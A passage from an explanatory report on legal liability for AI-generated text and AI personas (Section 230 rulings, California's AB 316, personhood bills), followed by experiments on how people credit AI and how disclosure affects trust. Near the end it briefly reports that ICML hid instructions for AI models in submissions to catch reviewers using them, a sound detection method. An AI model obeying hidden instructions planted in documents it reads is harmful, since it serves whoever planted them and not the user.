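Two rulings issued on March 24, 2026, by Richard Seeborg, a federal judge in California, show where the boundary may lie. Both concerned fraudulent Facebook advertisements for Chinese penny stocks, and Goldman (2026) compares them in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*. In *Bouck v. Meta*, the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's AI advertising tool had written some of the false text. Seeborg acknowledged that scammers had inspired the text but said the "language is still the creation of Meta," so Section 230 did not block the claim. In *Suddeth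 v. Meta*, the plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread the scammers' advertisements, and Section 230 protected the company.

The Bouck plaintiffs won very little, because Seeborg dismissed their case in June. Their argument that Meta wrote the false statements had turned the case into one about misrepresentations to investors, and federal securities law barred them from bringing such claims under state law. According to Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, the March ruling was still the first by a court in the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, to let a claim proceed on the theory that a platform's AI tool made the platform the creator of someone else's unlawful advertisement.

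Companies don't seem to have much confidence in the defense either. None of Google's three arguments for dismissing Starbuck's case was about Section 230. Character.AI had not used that defense in a lawsuit over its chatbots, according to Fortune (2025).

Courts have not settled how to treat text that mixes sources. An AI summary might accurately repeat a false accusation from a website, or combine two true reports into a false one. Goldman reads Seeborg's ruling as leaving protection for material the model copies word for word, but not for anything new. Emilie, the Character.AI psychiatrist, would be a mixed case because a user wrote her description but the company's model generated her invalid license number.

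The defence may also have become less useful. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 protects companies from liability but not from being sued. Techdirt objects that Section 230's main benefit had been to end bad cases before they became expensive.

### Laws against blaming the AI

A California law known as AB 316, in effect since January 1, 2026, bars the defense Rivers attributed to Air Canada. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

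AB 316 doesn't create a new right to sue. A plaintiff must still prove a duty, carelessness, causation and damage, where the claim requires them. Defendants can still argue that something else caused the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that another person was more at fault, so an operator that can't blame its chatbot can still blame the chatbot's developer. OpenAI could therefore have made all the arguments that won its case against Walters even if AB 316 had applied.

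Other states have responded to the same excuse by declaring that an AI is not a legal person. Idaho and Utah have enacted such laws, and legislators have proposed them in Ohio, Pennsylvania, Oklahoma, Missouri, South Carolina and Washington, according to Terjesen and Ryall's *Why States Are Right To Reject AI Legal Personhood* (2026). Missouri's *HB 1769* would declare AI systems "non-sentient" for all purposes of state law and bar people from marrying them.

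These laws change little for now, because American courts don't treat AI systems as legal persons. They guard against a future in which a company could register its AI as a legal person with no money and tell victims to sue the AI instead. But an operator can already do something similar by running a persona through a limited company with no assets. Requiring whoever runs the AI to carry insurance would protect victims better.

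Delaware, where many American companies are registered, is by contrast considering a new legal entity for AI agents. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) describes an "Artificial Intelligence Company," which the state would first test under supervision. According to Spotlight Delaware (2026), AI agents would oversee the company's entire business, and legislators will probably receive the bill in 2027. If it passes, an AI persona could be the public face of a company that AI also manages. It would then be much less remarkable to argue, as Air Canada in effect did about its chatbot, that the AI is "a separate legal entity."

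### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think the problem is more than a legal one. In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap." We normally hold people responsible for a machine's behaviour if they can predict and control it. A learning machine can behave in ways that neither its maker nor its user could have predicted. It then seems unfair to blame either of them, and it makes no sense to blame the machine, so nobody is responsible.

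In *Walters v. OpenAI*, ChatGPT produced a false accusation of a crime and the court found nobody at fault, which comes close to such a gap. Legislators could close the gap by making developers pay for harmful errors regardless of fault, as manufacturers often must for defective products. The Georgia court refused to do this through defamation law.

For AI personas, the simpler reply is usually that the operator can read the text before deciding whether to publish it, even if they may be unable to predict what the model will write. The model's unpredictability is a good reason to check. Setting up a persona to post automatically is also the operator's choice. Seeborg made a similar point when Meta explained that software, not people, had reviewed the fraudulent advertisements. He wrote that using the software was Meta's decision, so it could not "claim it had no idea what was going on."

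Goldman reasonably objects that the judge reached this conclusion without considering when a company knows something that only its software has processed. An operator who chooses not to read a text is responsible for taking a risk, but doesn't necessarily know of a particular falsehood in it. Taking that risk may be enough to prove negligence but not the actual malice that a public figure must prove.

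The reply is also weaker for live chatbots, since nobody can read each answer before the user does. But the company still chose to offer the chatbot, to give it a doctor's title or to leave it running after complaints. In another case from summer 2026, the Ninth Circuit held that under the federal hacking law, it is a person who accesses a computer, not an AI agent. According to Techdirt, the hard part is working out which person that is.

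### A wrong dose in an e-book

Suppose an online bookshop sells a guide to herbal remedies by Willa Thorne, "a herbalist with 30 years of experience." Thorne is an AI persona. A chatbot wrote the guide, and a misplaced decimal point makes its daily dose of licorice root ten times too high. Too much licorice can lower the body's potassium and disturb the heartbeat. A reader follows the guide for a month and ends up in the hospital.

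Whomever the reader sues, she must show that she followed the book and that the licorice made her ill. She should save a copy of the page, because the operator can correct an e-book at any time. The rest depends on the defendant, and under US law it would probably look like this:

| Defendant | What the reader would have to prove | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | It owed readers a duty of care, published the dose carelessly, and she reasonably relied on it | Finding the operator; any warning in the book |
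| Publisher | It had promised to check the dose, or knew it was wrong | Courts rarely require publishers to check facts |
| Bookshop platform | The platform itself created the dangerous text | Section 230 |
| Developer | A defect in the model or the developer's carelessness caused the injury, even though the operator chose to publish | The operator's own fault; proving what a careful developer would have done |

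The reader's strongest claim is against the operator. It knew that Thorne had no experience, and it used the claimed 30 years to persuade people to trust the dose. She could therefore claim deliberate misrepresentation as well as carelessness. Unlike Riehl, she had no reason to suspect that a chatbot had written the text. If the operator had called Thorne a doctor or used the book to advertise its own supplements, laws on professional titles or advertising could also apply.

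The publisher could cite *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, a helpful precedent. Two people who relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to pick wild mushrooms became so ill that they needed liver transplants. In 1991 the Ninth Circuit held that the publisher had no duty to investigate the book's accuracy, and that product liability law did not cover the ideas in it. The reader's lawyer could reply that Putnam had human authors to rely on, whereas a publisher who knows Thorne is an AI persona knows that no herbalist chose the dose. If the operator published the book itself, it would be liable as the operator anyway.

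The bookshop is probably safe as long as other people supplied the text. In *Doe v. Snap, Inc* (2025), the Delaware Superior Court dismissed claims against Snap, Verizon and Apple over material that another man had created. The plaintiff had called the claims negligence, failure to warn and design defect, among other things, but Goldman explains in *Section 230 Preempts Predator Access Claims Against Apple, Snap, and Verizon* that the labels made no difference. The bookshop's position would be worse if its own AI had translated the guide and moved the decimal point, because under Seeborg's reasoning in *Bouck* the wrong dose would be the shop's own creation.

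The reader might try a product liability claim against the developer. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let such claims proceed against Character.AI over the design of its app, but not over the ideas its characters expressed. A wrong number in a sentence looks more like an expressed idea than a design defect. The developer would also argue that the operator should have checked the dose, an argument AB 316 still allows.

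An anonymous operator can defeat the strongest of these claims without disputing it. The reader can sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to order the bookshop to hand over the account details. The shop must know where it sends the royalties, so this may work. But the account may be in a borrowed name or belong to a foreign company with no assets. A lawyer paid only out of the damages will want to know who could pay them before taking the case. In California, the reader generally has two years to sue, and she may spend much of that time trying to identify the operator.

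Federal law gives her little help. The INFORM Consumers Act requires online marketplaces to verify the identity of sellers with high sales, but it covers only physical goods. A marketplace would have to verify a busy seller of licorice root but not the person who publishes a guide to the dose. That person can withdraw the guide after the first complaint and sell it again under another herbalist's name.

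## Experiments on how people credit AI and react to disclosure

Rules on bylines and labels are based on the assumptions that people will credit an AI if they have to, that readers will hold the human behind a text responsible, and that readers will pay attention to labels. Experiments support these assumptions only in part. People tend to give an AI less credit than a human for the same work, and they trust someone less if that person admits to using AI. The evidence on blame is mixed. Most of the studies are small or use imaginary situations, so the direction of their results matters more than the exact percentages.

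### Who signs an AI's postcard

In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023) had 30 people create postcards from an imaginary trip to New York and post them on a website. Each person wrote one postcard alone and produced three with GPT-3. They could change up to 30 words of one AI draft, chose another from a set of three, and had to accept the last as it was. The website had an author field where they could type anything.

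When asked whom each text should belong to, participants mostly placed the AI's postcards closer to the AI than to themselves. Yet for each kind of AI postcard, only six or seven of the 30 participants mentioned the AI in the author field, and most signed their own names. The team calls this mismatch the AI ghostwriter effect. Training GPT-3 on a participant's own writing made no detectable difference. One participant worried that recipients "would feel offended if they thought I couldn't be bothered." The Vanderbilt students felt roughly that way about their university's email.

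In a second study, 96 people received two postcards, one supposedly by an AI and one supposedly by a human ghostwriter called Sasha. GPT-3 had written both. This time the author field was a menu that included "AI," "GPT-3," "Human," "Sasha" and the participant's own name. 71 people credited the AI and 79 credited the human.

The share who credited the AI rose from about a fifth to about three-quarters. The studies differed in other ways, but the menu is the most likely reason, which is encouraging for publishers that plan to require an AI statement. The gap between the AI and Sasha is less convincing. It is only eight people, and the paper's test statistic of 31.92 can't be right for those counts, because the named test could give at most 8. Participants also had little to lose by telling the truth about an imaginary postcard, while a scientist or novelist has more reason to leave the AI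 out.

### Less credit for the same work

He, Houde and Weisz (2025), in *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?*, surveyed 155 employees of a large technology company. Each imagined writing something at work with a partner. For 77 of them the partner was an "AI system," and for the other 78 it was a colleague. They then chose how to share the credit for 18 levels and kinds of help, on a seven-step scale that ran from sole authorship for themselves to sole authorship for the partner. The average answers translate into these credits:

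| What the partner did | Credit for an AI | Credit for a colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected spelling and grammar | None | Acknowledgment |
| Wrote a few sentences | Acknowledgment | Secondary author |
| Added new ideas | Secondary author | Secondary author |
| Wrote about half the text | Secondary author | Equal author |
| Wrote most of the text | Primary author | Primary author |
| Wrote all of it | Primary author | Sole author |

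The categories make some gaps look larger than they are. For half the text, the two averages differed by only half a step. Still, the AI's average was usually lower.

The exceptions were cases where the partner volunteered a complete text or recommendations. An AI that did this received slightly more credit on average than a colleague who did the same, though these differences could be due to chance. One participant said that an AI asked to write an article would not have done so "without my drive in the process," so the person giving the instructions deserved a share of the credit. If others reason the same way, AI agents that choose their own tasks may get more credit than the chatbots of 2023 did.

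These employees gave AI more credit than the journals do. By their standard, ChatGPT would have been the primary author of the *Oncoscience* article on rapamycin, since it wrote most of the text. But the survey asked about credit, not about accountability for errors, which is the journals' main reason for banning AI authors. The sample was also unusual, because nearly a third of participants developed, designed or studied generative AI in their jobs.

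### Can an AI take the blame?

A "moral crumple zone" is normally a human who takes the blame for a machine. *AI as a moral crumple zone* (Hohenstein and Jung, 2020) found signs that a machine can also take the blame for a human. The researchers recruited 113 university students and analyzed 98 of their chats. Each student had to agree with a partner on a ranking of nine people, the first five of whom would get a place in a lifeboat. The partner was secretly working for the researchers, and either cooperated or kept objecting until time ran out. Half the students used WhatsApp, and the others used Google Allo, an app that suggested AI-written replies they could send with a tap.

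Afterward, the students divided 100% of the responsibility for the outcome. When the chat had failed, WhatsApp users assigned 83.5% to their partner, but Allo users assigned only 64%. The students' own share hardly changed. Allo users assigned the rest to the AI, about 16% on average, though much of that came from a few students who blamed it heavily. When the chat had succeeded, they assigned the AI almost nothing.

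The partner never used the suggested replies, so the AI had written none of the messages that blocked the agreement, but some students still blamed it. The result is hard to interpret because only Allo users could assign responsibility to an AI, and a third option of almost any kind might have drawn some points away from the partner. Each group also had only about 24 students, and the two apps differed in more than their AI.

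A larger and later study, *Can ChatGPT be an author?*, points the other way. Formosa, Bankins and colleagues (2025) asked 602 people about an author who had received a low, medium or high degree of help with a short novel. The amount of help affected how much responsibility people assigned to the author, but whether it came from a human or an AI did not. People also held an AI assistant less responsible than a human one. Using an AI therefore gave the author no extra protection from responsibility. However, nothing had gone wrong with the novel, whereas the lifeboat chats had failed, and people may look for someone to blame only after a failure.

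The same people thought it more important to disclose a human's help than an AI's. In the second postcard study, 65.6% of participants favored requiring credit for a human ghostwriter, slightly more than the 61.5% who favored it for an AI.

People in all these studies knew that a human was involved, but followers of an AI doctor on Instagram often don't. They see a face, a name and a white coat, and the operator may not be mentioned anywhere. If people shift some blame from a chat partner to an app's suggested replies, they might shift more to a character with a face, but nobody seems to have measured this. People can still blame the operator when the operator is well known, as critics of *Burnout From Humans* did when they blamed Vanessa Andreotti and not Aiden. Putting the operator's name beside the persona's would at least let readers choose whom to blame.

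### Admitting AI use costs trust

The most extensive evidence on disclosure comes from Schilke and Reimann (2025), who ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people. In every experiment, participants had less trust in people who disclosed using AI than in people who didn't. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, gives three of the results. Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted companies 18% less when the companies' advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed it 20% less.

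Trust fell even when people softened the disclosure by saying that they had used AI only for proofreading or that a human had reviewed its output. It fell whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, so an honest operator can't avoid the loss of trust by explaining that the law requires the label. Trust also fell, though less, among people who liked technology and considered AI accurate.

Schilke and Reimann's 2026 follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, examines why disclosure lowers trust. They analyzed written interviews, then ran and repeated an experiment with short scenarios. Disclosure made the work seem less typical of how people do such a job. It also made the person seem less committed to the job and less authentic, and trust fell as a result. In one of their examples, a manager uses ChatGPT to shortlist job candidates. Her colleagues may feel that she is avoiding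 a judgment she should make herself, even if the shortlist is good.

Scenarios like these mostly show how people judge strangers. A reader who already trusts an author may react differently, as Dougald did when his friend Andreotti announced a book with an AI. The two researchers also say the penalty may fade as AI use becomes ordinary.

### Belief, trust and buying

Labels have different effects on whether people trust an author, believe what the author wrote, and buy something. A person can distrust an author and still believe the text, or believe it and not buy anything.

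Disclosure labels seem to have the least effect on belief. In a survey experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, labeling AI-generated political messages as such did not stop people from believing them (PsyPost, *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing them*). A 2026 evidence review by the Social Science Research Council finds that labels reduce the credibility of content modestly on average, with effects that vary too widely to rely on labels alone. A label on a false health claim may therefore make viewers think less of the account while many still believe the claim.

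Trust in news depends partly on how detailed the AI disclosure is, but two studies found different effects. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) tested 40 people with articles that had no disclosure, a single line or a detailed explanation. Only the detailed explanation lowered their trust and their willingness to subscribe, though both kinds of disclosure made them more likely to check the sources. In *See, trust, and interact* (2026), Chen, Lai and colleagues tested 60 high-school students in Henan, China, and found that a simple label lowered their trust in news and their willingness to share it. With samples this small, the difference could be due to chance, or to the students' age.

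Trusting News' *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences* reports that, in newsrooms' own comparisons, learning that a newsroom had used AI affected readers more than any explanation of why it had done so or who had checked the result. The details that help readers find out who is accountable may therefore do little to regain their trust.

The best figures on buying come from advertising. According to MediaCat's *AI disclosure*, Patil and Rice analyzed eight studies, some with data from Meta, and found that AI disclosures reduced the share of people who clicked on an ad by 2.23 percentage points. People took the label as a sign of low effort and assumed that the product was poor too. The effect was stronger for handmade goods and weaker for brands that advertised their efficiency. MediaCat doesn't give the share who clicked without a label, and a click is not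 a purchase, so it is hard to tell how much business a company would lose.

The same article describes a small interview study in which people aged 18 to 30 preferred ads "created with AI assistance and human supervision" to "fully AI-generated" ones. This is compatible with the finding that gentle wording doesn't remove the penalty, because some labels can draw a smaller penalty than others and still be received worse than no disclosure.

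In a study by Shekar and colleagues, people rated AI-generated answers to medical questions as equal to or better than doctors' answers, especially when the AI's answers were accurate, but they trusted answers more when the researchers attributed them to a doctor. Glessmer (2025) quotes the study's abstract, which also reports that the label "doctor assisted by AI" brought no significant improvement. An operator who credits AI-generated medical advice to an invented doctor therefore increases trust in text that people already rate highly.

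There is much less evidence on spiritual advice. A 2023 study found that thinking about God makes people more willing to accept an AI's recommendations, but that doesn't show how followers of a supposedly human monk react to an AI label. Reporters interviewed two followers of Yang Mun, who reacted in opposite ways.

### When silence pays

If disclosing AI use lowers trust, honest operators lose trust that silent ones keep unless someone exposes them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that disclosure lowers trust in an operator by 20 points and exposure lowers it by 40. The expected loss from silence is then 40 points multiplied by the chance of exposure, which is less than the loss from disclosure whenever that chance is below one half. More generally, silence has the smaller expected loss as long as the chance of exposure is less than the loss from disclosure divided by the loss from exposure.

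Undisclosed AI use often seems unlikely to be discovered. In the experiments described in Katie Couric Media's *Most People Don't Realize When a Personal Message They Receive Was Written by AI*, readers who weren't told about AI use didn't suspect it. The researchers add that most people can't reliably recognize AI text even with detection tools, especially when a human wrote part of it.

The longer operators keep a persona running, the greater the risk of exposure. A 5% chance each month would add up to about 46% over a year. But operators can retire a name before anyone looks closely, as happened when Drew Ortiz's reviews in Sports Illustrated were reassigned to the name Sora Tanaka.

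Hiding AI use also helps to sustain the penalty for disclosing it. Ye describes a "dark forest of effort," in which workers hide how they use AI and see only their colleagues' finished work, so nobody learns how common AI use is. Disclosure reduces trust partly because AI use seems unusual, so each person who hides it makes disclosure slightly more damaging for the next.

In the three experiments in *AI-Mediated Communication*, from 2019, before ChatGPT, people trusted Airbnb hosts less if they believed that an AI had written the hosts' profiles, but only when they thought that humans had written some of the profiles and AI the others. A labeling rule that only honest operators follow creates this kind of mixture. The result suggests that labels would reduce trust less if every operator had to label AI text and nearly all did, because a label would no longer single anyone out. It is uncertain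 whether this would work for doctors or monks, whose followers expect a human.

### Does exposure cost more?

A common argument against staying silent about AI use is that getting caught is worse than disclosing it. Schilke and Reimann tested this in the same series of experiments and found that trust fell further when a third party revealed the AI use than when the user disclosed it. Schilke told Ober that exposure is "the worst possible outcome as far as trust is concerned." In University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025), they conclude that being upfront may be the better policy, and that the threat of exposure can make people comply if organizations enforce their rules strictly.

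A larger penalty for exposure makes honesty worthwhile only if exposure is likely enough, and organizations can make it more likely. ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, hid instructions for AI models to catch reviewers who broke its rules by using one. According to Ye, the conference then rejected hundreds of submissions linked to reviews that appeared to break those rules. But the method couldn't show which reviewers understood and could defend the reviews they had submitted.

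The reply is weaker for personas, because the experiments measured trust in a person whose identity was known. An anonymous operator can drop a persona that has lost trust and start another. Exposure also doesn't always hurt the persona or its operator. Yang Mun kept his large following for months after journalists had identified his operator, and Andrea Colamedici became better known after the public learned he had invented Jianwei Xun. These cases don't show what would have happened without exposure, but neither operator has an obvious reason to wish he had disclosed earlier. Instagram's threat to reduce the reach of unlabeled AI profiles may be a stronger deterrent, since it affects the operator's income whatever the followers think.

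### The untested case: an AI coauthor with a name

None of these experiments put a named AI persona on a byline. He and colleagues told participants only that their partner was an "AI system." In the postcard study, the human ghostwriter had a first name, while the AI appeared as "AI" or "GPT-3," so the comparison can't show what effect a name has. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) notes that much of the existing research simply compares fully human writing with AI-assisted writing.

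A name like Aiden Cinnamon Tea might earn the AI more credit, just as a colleague gets more credit than a system. It might also draw blame away from the human coauthor, or remind readers of the AI on every page and lower their trust in the whole book. A more ordinary name, such as Klara Indernach, might have no effect on readers who assume it belongs to a woman.

To separate these possibilities, researchers could give readers the same guide to herbal remedies, containing a wrong dose, under four bylines: a human author, a human author with a note about AI, a human and a named AI coauthor, and an AI persona with its operator named below. They would ask whether readers believed the advice, trusted the author and would buy the guide. Then they would reveal the error and ask readers who was to blame and whom they would contact. The studies of labels described here measured reactions before any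 such error came to light, so they can't show whom readers would blame or contact.
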